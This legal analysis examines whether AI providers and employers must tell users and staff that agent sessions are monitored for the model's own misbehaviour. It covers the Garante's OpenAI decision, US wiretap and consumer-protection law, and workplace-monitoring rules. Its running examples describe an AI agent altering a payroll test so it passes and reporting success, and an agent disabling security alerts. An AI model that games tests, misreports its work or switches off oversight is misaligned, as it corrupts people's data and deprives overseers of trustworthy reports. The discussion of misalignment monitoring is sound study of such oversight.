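Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, came closer than any other to testing an AI company's privacy notice. It began investigating after a ChatGPT bug on March 20, 2023 (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). In its decision, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and, according to Chiara (2025), ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign.

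The Garante found shortcomings in OpenAI's privacy policy under Articles 12 and 13. It also found that OpenAI had started training its models without first identifying a legal basis, hadn't reported the data breach to the Garante, and had no system for checking users' ages. The privacy-policy finding applied the same transparency rules that a complaint about misbehavior monitoring would rely on, although the case was not about monitoring.

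On March 18, 2026, Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the Garante's decision because the Garante was the wrong authority to make it. When a company processes data across borders, the authority in the country where it has its main or only EU base normally takes the lead. The Irish authority had recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such a base on February 15, 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened its sanctions case and almost nine months before it issued the fine.

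The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by February 2024, and it had sent Ireland its files only on the violations it considered continuing. The court rejected that argument, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. It also thought the Garante's distinction would create uncertainty, because a court would have to study the violations before it knew which authority was competent.

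The court did not decide any of OpenAI's other objections, including those about transparency. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the day after the hearing, made the ruling sound broader by describing it as overturning the substance of the decision. After the full reasons became public in May, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

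Providers can therefore learn little from the case about what a notice must say, and OpenAI can't cite it as approval of its policy. In practice, the case affects which authority decides a complaint. If the accountant complained about OpenAI's misbehavior monitoring, the Irish authority would normally take the lead, even if the accountant lived in Rome.

### Where the United Kingdom differs

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, including the duty to state purposes and legal bases, so British users are owed much the same notice as users in the EU. OpenAI names its American company as the controller for British users and its Irish company for users in the European Economic Area. The Irish authority has no lead role in British cases, so the UK regulator can act on its own.

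The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, which a company can rely on without weighing them against the interests of the people whose data it uses. The list includes preventing and detecting crime. A provider may be able to rely on this when it scans for fraud by its users, but it would still have to do the ordinary balancing when it monitors for model misbehavior that isn't a crime, such as an agent altering a test to make it pass.

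The Act also confirms that commercial research can count as scientific research, and it lets a company skip notice of a new purpose if that purpose is solely research and informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Unlike in the EU, this exemption can apply to data collected directly from the person. A provider that can show every user a pop-up would have trouble proving disproportionate effort, but it might succeed for old sessions from closed accounts.

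### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU may soon loosen some of these rules. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that includes exceptions from the duty to inform, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*. The member states announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) that they had agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but none of the GDPR changes is law yet. The separate part of the package on AI rules passed on June 29, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

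Mondaq's *EU Omnibus* explains that the Commission wanted to exempt companies from Article 13's notice requirement where they have a clear and limited relationship with the person, process data with low intensity, and can reasonably assume that the person already has the information. The Council also supports lighter duties in low-risk situations. An AI provider would struggle to fit misbehavior monitoring into the proposed exemption, because reading whole sessions, including the salary files in them, is not low-intensity processing, and most users don't already know that the provider checks its agents for cheating.

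A new Article 88bis would cover legitimate interests and AI. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the privacy group noyb says the article would presume that companies using or training AI have an overriding legitimate interest. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, called the change a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The Society for Computers & Law, by contrast, says the same part of the Council's text clarifies the lawful bases while keeping safeguards.

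If noyb is right, a provider could scan the payroll session without having to show that the 200 employees' interests don't override its own. The Council's text refers to the right to object, so the accountant could still object. A presumption about the legal basis wouldn't by itself remove the duty to state the purpose.

The package would allow companies to process sensitive data when developing and operating AI systems, and the Council has added safeguards to this exception. The exception could resolve the union dues problem in the provider's favor if a monitor counts as part of operating an AI system.

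The Council would keep the current definition of personal data and add an Article 25a on when coded data count as personal. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), this reflects the *EDPS v SRB* judgment. Noyb thinks the change would narrow the GDPR and regularly leave user IDs and similar codes outside it. If so, a provider could more easily argue that the GDPR doesn't cover sessions stored under a code. On Lewis Silkin's reading, little would change for the accountant, because a provider that holds the account details can still identify the person behind the code.

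The Council supports defining scientific research by general principles and exempting it from some obligations. Depending on the final wording, these exemptions could matter more to misbehavior monitoring than the general exception to the notice requirement, because a provider could present its study of cheating agents as research.

The European Parliament still has to take a position before talks with the Council can begin, The Brussels Times reported in October in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Most of the center-right European People's Party favors looser rules, while center-left members have tried to keep the current ones, according to noyb. Until Parliament and the Council agree, providers have to write their notices under the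 current GDPR.

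## What do US wiretap, privacy and consumer laws require?

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Its wiretap laws probably let a provider check its own agent's sessions without telling the user why, as long as the user deals with the provider directly. The provider faces more risk when its model runs inside another company's app, especially in California. California's privacy law also requires large companies to state why they collect people's data, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can act against a notice that misleads people by leaving something out. (Other laws put duties on employers, such as New York's on workplace monitoring, or on developers of the most capable models, such as California's on frontier AI.)

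No US court appears to have ruled on monitoring for a model's own misbehavior. The closest cases concern email scanning and AI tools that listen to phone calls.

### The federal Wiretap Act

Suppose the payroll accountant lives in California and repairs the program through a personal subscription. Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968, mainly with telephone calls in mind, and extended it to electronic messages in 1986. Under section 2511 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2021), anyone who intentionally intercepts a wire, oral or electronic communication can be imprisoned for up to five years and sued.

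Intercepting a communication means acquiring its contents with a device. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the acquisition must happen while the communication is in transit. A monitor that reads stored transcripts days later is therefore probably not intercepting them. The Stored Communications Act separately protects stored messages, but it exempts access that the service provider authorizes.

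A live monitor is closer to a wiretap, but one of the Act's exceptions lets a private person or company intercept a communication to which it is a party. The accountant sends instructions to OpenAI's service, so OpenAI is most naturally the other party. Its purpose matters only if it intercepts the message in order to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as invading someone's privacy), so it makes no difference whether it is looking for fraud by the accountant or cheating by the agent.

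The party exception is less certain to cover messages that the agent handles for the accountant. If a colleague emails the accountant about overtime and the agent reads the email, the colleague wrote to the accountant, not to OpenAI. But federal law requires only one party's consent, and the accountant can give it. An email already in the inbox is also no longer in transit.

### Checking the equipment or listening to the customer

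Another exception lets the staff of communications providers intercept communications while doing work necessary to provide the service or to protect the provider's rights or property. But companies that offer "wire" service to the public may not listen in at random except for "mechanical or service quality control checks".

The law has long distinguished between checking the quality of a service and listening in on its customers. A telephone company could sample calls to check its lines and its operators' work, but not to find out what its customers were doing.

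Monitoring for the model's misbehavior would fall on the permitted side of that line more easily than monitoring for misuse by users. In the payroll session, the agent is the equipment, and it malfunctioned when it altered the test. Reading a random sample of sessions to find out how often agents cheat looks much like a quality check, while reading one to find dishonest accountants does not.

The comparison has a weakness, though. A technician can hear a crackle on the line without following the conversation, but a monitor has to read the accountant's instructions to check whether the agent is misbehaving.

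The ban on random monitoring also doesn't directly govern text. Under the Act, a wire communication carries a human voice, while typed instructions are an electronic communication. A provider of text agents that relied on this exception would still have to show that its monitoring was necessary to the service or to protecting its property. The ban might apply if an accountant spoke to the agent aloud, but a court would first have to accept that an AI company provides a wire communication service to the public, which is far from certain.

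### The Gmail ruling

The Act's definition of an intercepting device excludes equipment that a communications provider uses "in the ordinary course of its business". If that exclusion covered everything a company does for profit, the provider could read messages for almost any reason. The best-known ruling against that broad reading is the Northern District of California's *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2013). Google scanned emails to target advertising and, according to the plaintiffs, to build profiles of users. It asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the scanning was ordinary business and that everyone involved had consented.

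Judge Lucy Koh refused, holding that the exception protects a provider only if the interception helps to deliver the communication or is incidental to delivering it. In an earlier case, the internet provider EarthLink had kept receiving emails sent to a closed account because it had no way to bounce them back. By contrast, the plaintiffs said Google could have run Gmail without reading emails for advertising.

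Koh supported this reading by citing the limit on random monitoring, which Koh described as applying to electronic services. The Code applies that limit only to wire services, so that part of the reasoning is weak.

Monitoring that catches an agent altering a payroll test is easier to defend as part of the service than advertising is. Koh thought spam filtering, for example, might qualify as part of the service. A provider has a weaker argument if it keeps the session so its researchers can study cheating, because the accountant's repair doesn't depend on that research.

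Koh also held that the exception can't apply when a provider goes beyond its own privacy policy. The plaintiffs alleged that Google's policies listed everything it could collect and that the contents of emails were not on the list. A provider that publishes what looks like a complete list of reasons for monitoring, but leaves out the model's misbehavior, is open to the same argument and might have been better off publishing no list.

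The part of the ruling most relevant to notice is its discussion of consent. Google's 2007 terms reserved the right to "pre-screen, review, flag, filter, modify, refuse or remove" content. Taken alone, those words would cover nearly any scanning, but the next sentence was about filtering out sexual material. Koh held that users who accepted the terms had agreed, at most, to screening for objectionable content. Because scanning for advertising was allegedly a separate process, that consent did not cover it.

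By the same reasoning, a user who accepts monitoring for their own misuse has arguably not accepted monitoring for the model's misbehavior. OpenAI runs its misalignment monitor separately from its other safety checks, which strengthens the parallel. But Koh decided only whether the case could go ahead, and advertising is a less sympathetic purpose than catching a cheating agent. A provider that is a party to the conversation doesn't need consent under the Act anyway.

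Judges have also disagreed with Koh about the exception for ordinary business. In December 2013, a magistrate judge of the same court applied it far more broadly to very similar claims against Google, according to a commentary on JD Supra.

A more recent case, *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, favors AI companies. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes how a woman sued over calls to a dental clinic. The phone company RingCentral had used AI to transcribe and summarize the calls and to judge the speakers' mood. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed the claim because AI analysis was essential to what RingCentral sold, an "AI-powered business communications platform". The court thought the exception applied whether read narrowly or broadly. The plaintiff tried again and lost in July, as Becker's Dental reported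 in *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*.

An AI provider could use the same reasoning. It would be most convincing if the provider openly sold its agent as monitored, because monitoring is harder to call essential to the service if customers have never heard of it. The Illinois court also distinguished cases in which a company intercepts messages for a separate business purpose, such as advertising, and research for future models could fall into that group.

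### California's wiretap law when the user deals with the provider

The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), passed in 1967, requires the consent of everyone in a conversation. Section 631 prohibits tapping a telephone line or reading a message in transit without that consent, using information obtained that way, or helping someone else do any of this. People can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving that they lost money, which explains why the law attracts so many class actions.

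California courts exempt a party to the conversation from section 631. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man recorded his own telephone call, and the court reasoned that nobody is surprised that the person at the other end is listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had someone else listen secretly to her call with her former husband. The California Supreme Court allowed his claim because an "unannounced second auditor", which it said could be a person or a machine, had listened to the call.

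A lawyer for the accountant could argue that a monitoring model is this kind of second auditor. The accountant knows one model is reading the instructions and may not know about the other. But both models belong to the provider the accountant chose to write to, whereas the listener in *Ribas* was an outsider. The argument would be stronger if the provider sent sessions to another company for checking.

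CIPA's section 632 also prohibits recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. It fits text agents poorly, because users can scroll back through a session and so can hardly claim not to know that the provider records it.

### When the model runs inside another company's app

Now suppose the accountant uses an app from a payroll software company, which sends the accountant's messages to a provider's model. The accountant believes only the payroll company receives them.

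Federal courts in California have used two tests to decide whether a vendor in this position is a third party. Under the extension test, the vendor is like a tape recorder that the business rents, and it becomes a third party only if it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Under the capability test, the vendor is a third party if it could use the conversation that way, even if it doesn't.

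*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) made the capability test important for AI companies. The plaintiffs had called businesses, including a cell phone company, whose call centers used a Google product that transcribes calls and suggests replies to staff. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that the court chose the capability test because section 631 already has a clause about using information, so a judge shouldn't read the same requirement into the other clauses. Google's terms allowed it to use call data for its own purposes if the business customer gave permission, and the court inferred from this that Google was capable of doing so.

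Google replied that its contracts forbade it to use the data without permission. According to the National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025), the court held that a contractual ban doesn't remove the ability to use the data. A technical barrier might remove it, so a provider whose customers hold the encryption keys has a better argument than Google had, although the provider's software still reads the session.

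Later rulings have mostly followed *Ambriz*. In the Northern District of California's *Eliza Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a woman ordering a pizza from Domino's by phone gave her address and credit card number to an AI assistant run by ConverseNow. The company advertised that its system learned from millions of calls. The court treated improving the product as ConverseNow's own purpose and let the case go ahead. Farley and Saladrigas report that another California court reached a similar result in November 2025 in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a case about software that analyzes calls for businesses.

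The most recent of these cases concerns Otter.ai, whose software joins online meetings and takes notes. On August 13, 2026, Judge Eumi Lee allowed federal and California wiretap claims against the company to proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) says that Otter presented itself as a service acting for the meeting's host. The judge found it plausible that Otter was an eavesdropper, because it allegedly kept conversations and used them to develop its own models.

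Federal law allows a recording if one party consents, unless the recording is made to further a crime or a tort. The account holder in that case had consented, so the plaintiffs argue, according to the law firm MoFo, that Otter recorded the meetings for such a purpose.

These cases create a problem for a provider that studies its model's conduct inside other companies' apps. If it uses what it learns from the payroll session about how its agents cheat to develop its next model, it is improving its own product, as ConverseNow did. Catching the altered test and warning the payroll company looks more like a service to that company. But under the capability test, a provider that only sends warnings could be a third party if it is able to use the session for research.

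| | The accountant uses the provider's own agent | The accountant uses a payroll company's app |
|---|---|---|
| Who seems to be at the other end? | The provider | The payroll company |
| Is the provider a party? | Almost certainly | Disputed, and in California it may be a third party |
| Whose consent is enough under federal law? | The provider needs none | The payroll company's |
| Whose consent does California require? | The provider probably needs none | The accountant's too, if the provider is a third party |

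The payroll company can reduce the risk by telling users, before they type anything, which AI provider reads their messages and that the provider may use them to study its models. A notice that says only "This chat may be monitored" probably wouldn't be enough, since it doesn't mention that another company is involved.

### How far the California cases go

All four rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true. Some similar claims have failed later, when the plaintiffs needed evidence. Inside Class Actions (2026) reports that a suit over a retailer's website chat failed because the plaintiff had no admissible evidence that the vendor intercepted messages on that site.

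The words "in transit" make claims about text particularly difficult. In October 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for a website operator because an outside analytics company had not read the plaintiff's communications in transit. Fisher Phillips quotes him as saying that "the language of CIPA is a total mess." OpenAI could use the same defense because its monitor reviews sessions alongside the agent, after at least some of the messages have arrived. But a plaintiff could instead point to the agent's own model, which has to read each message on arrival to answer it.

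Plaintiffs in federal court must also show a real injury. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), an appeals court held that routine tracking of a website visit caused no such injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that, after this ruling, the mere ability to misuse data may not count as one either. A session containing salary data is more private than a record of mouse clicks, and the judge in the Otter case accepted that secretly recording and keeping private conversations could be an injury.

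Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, treats the Otter decision as a sign of how courts may handle pending privacy claims involving ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. *Thele v. Google*, also pending, alleges that Google switched on Gemini features by default to analyze people's emails, chats and meetings. An agent that reads a user's inbox does something similar, though usually at the user's request.

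### California's rules on stating a purpose

The California Consumer Privacy Act is closer to the GDPR. It applies to businesses above a certain size, such as the large AI companies, and protects California residents, including employees. A business must tell people, at or before collection, what kinds of personal information it collects, why, and how long it keeps each kind. It must give a new notice before using the information for a purpose incompatible with the one it disclosed.

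The state's regulations add a test based on what an ordinary person would expect. A business may use personal information for purposes that fit people's reasonable expectations, or for another purpose that it has disclosed and that is compatible with the context. For anything else, it needs consent. The regulations judge expectations by:

- the relationship between the person and the business
- the type and amount of information
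- where the information came from and how the business handles it
- how clear and prominent the disclosures were
- how obvious it is that other companies are involved

The accountant's relationship with the provider favors monitoring, since someone who pays for an agent would expect the provider to make sure it works. The salary file and a notice that mentions only misuse weigh against it.

One example in the regulations helps providers. Under it, using someone's information to repair errors in a service they asked for is strongly linked to providing that service. Developing an unrelated facial recognition product is only weakly linked to providing cloud storage. Warning the accountant about the altered test is very close to repairing an error. Studying the session to improve the same agent falls between the two, but nearer to the repair.

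California probably doesn't require consent for misbehavior monitoring, but it does require the provider to state the purpose. It may allow vaguer wording than European regulators would. The statute's list of business purposes includes fixing errors and verifying or maintaining "the quality or safety" of a service, and a provider could copy those words into its notice. But the regulations also require a privacy policy to give people a meaningful understanding of why the business collects their information, and the statutory wording alone might not do that.

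When the employer buys the service, the provider usually acts as the employer's "service provider". The regulations then let it use personal information internally to improve the service, even if the contract doesn't mention this, but not to do work for someone else. California is therefore much more permissive than the EU about a provider learning from its customers' data. The provider also doesn't owe the 200 employees a notice at collection if it gets their salaries from someone else and doesn't sell or share that data.

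An accountant who found the notice inadequate could complain to the state's privacy agency or its attorney general, but couldn't sue over the notice under this law. More than a dozen other states require companies to disclose their purposes, though most of those laws don't cover people acting as employees.

### The FTC and misleading silence

Federal law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC enforces it. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

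Silence alone usually doesn't count as deception. In *International Harvester* (1984), a manufacturer had failed to warn farmers properly that its tractors could spray hot fuel. The FTC distinguished a half-truth, which misleads because of what the company did say, from a pure omission, where the company said nothing on the subject. It treated the failure to warn as an unfair practice rather than a deceptive one. Unfairness requires substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh, and monitoring for the model's misbehavior would rarely cause that kind of harm.

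A privacy notice that gives misuse as the reason for monitoring is more like a half-truth, because a reader could reasonably conclude that the company monitors only for misuse. A company that promised only to "monitor sessions to keep our service safe" would be harder to accuse of deception, even though it would have told the accountant less.

Disclosing the missing fact somewhere else may not solve the problem. In 2009, the FTC accused the retailer Sears of deceiving people who had installed software that Sears said would track their online browsing. Sears disclosed only deep in a long license agreement that the software also collected details of their bank statements and prescriptions. Sears settled the case. OpenAI's help page on paused chats is shorter and clearer than that agreement, but it is also easy to miss.

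In a February 2024 post, FTC staff also warned AI companies that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it adopts looser data practices and tells people only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy. The post isn't binding, but the FTC had already brought a case on the same principle in 2004, against Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics. Gateway had promised not to share customers' information, then rented it out and rewrote its policy afterward.

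This warning applies more to stored sessions than to new ones. A provider that updates its notice before it starts monitoring in September is not changing the terms of earlier sessions. But if it uses a payroll session from May, collected under a narrower promise, to study cheating by the model, a small edit to the privacy policy probably won't be enough.

### Would a reasonable user care?

An FTC case about misbehavior monitoring would probably depend on whether the omission was material. A provider has a good argument that it wasn't. The accountant already knows that software may read the whole session to look for misuse, so also checking for the model's misbehavior exposes no additional files. That check also helps the accountant, and people rarely turn down a product because the company checks it for faults.

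The accountant could reply that the monitor is also evidence about the product. The provider watches its agents because they sometimes cheat, and someone about to trust an agent with payroll would want to know that. The FTC presumes an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the information to evaluate the product. This argument is strong, but it concerns the agent's reliability, so a provider could answer it by warning users plainly that agents may alter tests and report success, without mentioning the monitor.

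The consequences of monitoring are a better reason to disclose it. If an accountant knew that the provider may stop the repair halfway or keep a flagged session for research, she might choose another product or first remove the names from the salary file. The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day storage showed that data practices affect purchases, but the customers in that dispute objected to the storage itself, not to an unstated purpose.

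On balance, the FTC would have a weak case against a provider that didn't disclose a live check whose only effect was to warn the user. It would have a much stronger case against a provider that gave misuse as its reason for reading sessions and then kept them to study its models. A fairly cheap survey could test this by showing some people a notice about misuse and others a notice about both purposes, then asking each group whether they would still upload the salary file.

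## Must employers tell staff that the agents they use are monitored?

An employer that monitors its staff's agent sessions usually has to tell the staff, even if it only wants to catch the agent's mistakes. A transcript of an accountant's payroll session, for example, shows what the accountant asked for, when, and with which files, as well as what the agent did. New York, Germany, the European Court of Human Rights and the UK's data-protection regulator differ on how much the employer's reason for monitoring matters.

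The question affects two groups of employees. Customers' staff, such as the accountant, use an agent that their employer buys, and the employer may receive alerts about their sessions. An AI company's staff, such as OpenAI's engineers, work for the company that runs the monitor. Some employers also buy separate software to monitor agents. Help Net Security's *DeepKeep’s AI Lens flags coding agent data leaks* (2026) describes a plug-in for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code that checks prompts, commands and file access. It logs the user's ID and the content of each prompt, so a security team that wanted information only about the agent would also get information about the developer.

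### New York's exemption for system maintenance

Suppose the accountant works in New York for a company that has set up OpenAI's alerts. Under *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 52-C*, a private employer that monitors employees' phone calls, email or internet use must give them written notice when it hires them, which they must acknowledge, and must post the notice where they can easily see it. The accountant's instructions travel to OpenAI over the internet, so monitoring an agent session very probably counts. The law took effect in May 2022, and Connecticut and Delaware have similar ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts Employee Monitoring Notification Law*.

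The employer only has to warn staff that it may monitor them "at any and all times and by any lawful means." It doesn't have to give a reason. An accountant who signed such a form in 2023 has probably received all the notice this law requires, even if the company started using agents three years later.

The employer's purpose matters only for an exemption, which covers processes, such as spam filtering, that meet three conditions. The process must be "designed to manage the type or volume" of email, voice mail or internet use, it must not target a particular individual, and the employer must run it "solely for the purpose of computer system maintenance and/or protection."

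Misbehavior monitoring fits badly because it mostly doesn't manage the type or volume of anything. A monitor that stops an agent from sending a salary file to an outside server arguably controls a type of internet use, but one that checks whether the agent rigged a test judges the quality of the agent's work.

The monitor does better on targeting at first, because it reads every covered session regardless of who started it. But when the security team responds to an alert by looking up the accountant's request, it is reading one person's session.

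The word "solely" is probably the biggest obstacle. Blocking an agent that is about to delete a database protects a computer system. Catching a wrong figure in a payroll test protects the payroll, which isn't quite the same. Studying the session to learn how often a model cheats is research. An employer that also used the alerts to assess its staff would plainly have a second purpose.

An employer would therefore be unwise to rely on the exemption, especially since a general notice is so easy to give. The penalties for breaking the law are small, however. The state attorney general can seek at most $500 for a first offense, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each one after that.

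This law also applies only to an employer that monitors. If OpenAI scans the session and the company never sets up alerts, the company can argue that it isn't monitoring anyone. OpenAI isn't the accountant's employer, so this law may not require anybody to tell the accountant.

### In Germany, it depends on what the technology can do

German employees can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, the council has a say over technology that is "bestimmt" to monitor employees' behavior or performance. "Bestimmt" can mean "intended," and if it does here, the rule might not cover a monitor aimed at the agent.

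Germany's highest labor court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, reads the rule differently. In *1 ABR 16/23* (2024), it confirmed that the rule covers technology that is objectively suitable for collecting information about employees' behavior or performance, whatever the employer intends.

In this case, a clothing chain planned to use about 34 headsets in one of its stores so that staff could talk to each other. Everyone wearing a headset could hear everyone else. The system couldn't record speech, but the court treated it as monitoring technology because managers could listen at any time and recognize people by their voices or what they said.

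The system also logged when each headset connected, and an IT team in Dublin could see those logs. But the court held that the logs didn't count as monitoring, because staff took headsets from a shared pool and nobody recorded who had which one. The court wasn't persuaded by the theoretical chance that a manager would happen to learn the ID of someone's headset.

Agent sessions are more like the voices than the connection logs, because the accountant normally signs in under their own name. A company that keeps its own records can trace an alert to that person. If the company received no alerts and kept no records, it could better argue that it can't learn anything about its staff from the monitor.

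It also doesn't seem to matter that the information comes from outside the company. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Mitbestimmung bei Einrichtung und Betrieb einer Facebookseite* (2016) held that an employer's Facebook page was monitoring technology because visitors could post comments about employees' conduct. A provider's alerts about agents similarly give the employer outside information, although they concern employees only indirectly.

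Where the rule applies, the employer needs the works council's agreement or, if they can't agree, a decision by a conciliation board. Giving notice is therefore not enough, but the accountant has no personal veto. In the headset case, the store's works council lost because the right belonged to the company-wide council, which had already made an agreement about the headsets. A company that introduces one agent in all its offices would probably have to negotiate with the company-wide council.

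An agreement doesn't make every kind of monitoring acceptable. In *1 ABR 46/15* (2017), the Bundesarbeitsgericht considered an agreement that let an employer continuously record and evaluate individual steps of people's work throughout the working day, and found this a serious intrusion. A monitor that reads every turn of every session collects at least as much detail, so a works council would have good reason to insist that nobody use that detail to compile statistics about staff.

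Anonymous reports may fall outside the rule, but only if the group is big enough. *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Smart Reports, which summarize for managers how a team uses Claude. Anthropic says it anonymizes the sessions. Under German case law, monitoring a group falls under the rule if the pressure on the group reaches its individual members, as it did for teams of six to eight people whose pay depended on their joint output. In a payroll department of three, a manager could probably guess who had done what.

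### What the European Court of Human Rights looks at

Bărbulescu, a Romanian employee, set up a Yahoo Messenger account on his employer's instructions to answer customers' questions. The company banned personal use of its equipment. It recorded his messages for about a week in July 2007, then confronted him with a 45-page transcript of his conversations with his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him. He knew about the ban, but apparently nobody had told him in advance how extensive the monitoring was or that the company might read the content of his messages.

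In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania's courts had failed to protect Bărbulescu's right to respect for his private life and correspondence. The European Court said that an employer "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero." The judgment sets out what states must do, so an employee would rely on it in a national court. It lists six factors for those courts to consider, and the table applies them to the accountant and to an engineer in a European office of OpenAI.

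| Factor | The accountant, whose employer gets alerts | The engineer at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear notice, given in advance | The employer must describe a monitor that another company runs | The company can describe its own monitor exactly |
| Extent of the monitoring, and how many people see the results | Software reads the whole session, and the employer can look up its own records | Software reads every internal Codex session, and security staff and researchers may see flagged ones |
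| Legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content | Protecting the payroll and the salary file from a faulty agent | Protecting systems, and learning how models misbehave |
| Less intrusive methods | Opening only the part of the session around the flag | The same, or using invented tasks for research |
| Consequences, and whether the results served the declared aim | A corrected test, or a reprimand | A better model, or a bad performance review |
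| Safeguards | A rule about who may open a flagged session | Keeping flagged sessions from the engineer's manager |

The employer's purpose matters both as a reason for monitoring and as a limit on using the results. A Romanian court had mentioned the risks of damaged computer systems and leaked trade secrets, but the European Court called these theoretical because nothing suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to them. An employer that monitors agents has better evidence of a real risk, since agents have altered tests and disabled security alerts. That evidence supports checking the agent's work, but not reading the accountant's private remarks in the same session.

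The Court protects workplace emails and information that comes from monitoring a person's internet use. An agent may well read the accountant's inbox, so monitoring the agent could capture protected material, even if an employer could fairly object that an instruction to software such as "fix the overtime calculation" isn't private correspondence.

### The UK regulator's guidance

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. In announcing it, the ICO (2023) told employers they must make workers aware of the nature and extent of monitoring and the reasons for it. A New York-style notice that gives no reason would therefore not be enough in the UK. The ICO is now reviewing at least part of the guidance because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

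The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* adds that employers shouldn't monitor people "just in case," and that being unsure of the reason for monitoring can have a negative effect on workers. If the accountant's employer is only checking the agent, saying so could remove much of that worry. The ICO also expects employers to consult workers or their representatives beforehand, unless there is a good reason not to. Asking each person for consent usually wouldn't work, because staff may feel they can't refuse.

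An employer also has to consider whether it needs to read the content at all. The ICO says in *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* that reading emails and messages is hard to justify if network traffic data would serve the purpose. Network data might show that an agent contacted an outside server, but it wouldn't show that an agent altered a payroll test. An employer could therefore justify reading content for that second check, but perhaps not for every other check it wants to run.

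The employer can't leave all this to the provider. The ICO says employers shouldn't assume that software they buy complies with the law. It also rejects the excuse that a customer demanded the monitoring. The excuse that the provider monitors sessions anyway is probably no better.

### The AI company's own staff

An AI company whose staff use its own agents is both employer and provider, so it can't blame a supplier for a gap in its notice. New York's exemption is also harder for it to use. OpenAI, for example, uses what its internal monitors find to study how models interpret instructions, which is hard to describe as "solely" maintenance or protection. Google DeepMind is based in London, so the ICO's guidance would apply if it monitors the coding agents its engineers use there.

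These employees probably expect more monitoring than an accountant does, and many of them understand why it matters. Meta's experience suggests that this may not be enough. According to the newsletter post *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work*, Meta recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI, and more than 1,500 of them signed a petition against it. The company paused the program in June 2026 after the data turned out to be visible to colleagues across the whole company.

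Staff at AI companies also face an unusual risk of being misunderstood, because they sometimes provoke a model into bad behavior to test it. A manager who opened one of those sessions without knowing it was a test might see only an employee urging a model to break the rules.

### When an alert about the agent reveals the employee's mistake

An agent at OpenAI disabled security alerts because its user had told it not to send Slack messages. A harsh manager could have called that instruction careless. Similarly, the accountant's employer might investigate an alert about the altered payroll test and find that the accountant had written, "Just make the test pass."

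According to *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026), no employer has been shown to have disciplined someone for what they typed into a company AI tool. But records of what people type often exist. Microsoft, for example, copies people's prompts to its Copilot assistant and the answers to a hidden folder in their mailbox, which compliance staff can search.

The employer has to correct the payroll, whoever caused the error, because 200 people depend on it. Punishing the accountant is a different use of the same information. The ICO gives the example of a company that uses swipe cards to protect a server room and doesn't use the entry times to evaluate performance. An employer that told staff it was only checking the agent would have trouble justifying a bad review based on an alert. Under *Bărbulescu*, a court should ask whether the employer had kept to its declared aim.

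The ICO's advice is strictest on secret monitoring, but even then it lets employers act on unrelated information that no employer could reasonably be expected to ignore. If the session showed serious wrongdoing, such as the accountant adding invented employees to the payroll, the company could surely act on it, but a clumsy prompt is far less serious.

A German works council could refuse to agree to the monitor unless the employer promised not to use its alerts in disciplinary cases. The council has less power if it learns about the monitor only after it is in use. Under the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 31/19* (2021), a council that an employer has bypassed can have the violation stopped, but can't demand that the employer undo its consequences. An employee might therefore have to challenge a warning or dismissal alone. New York's notice law doesn't restrict what an employer does with the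 results.
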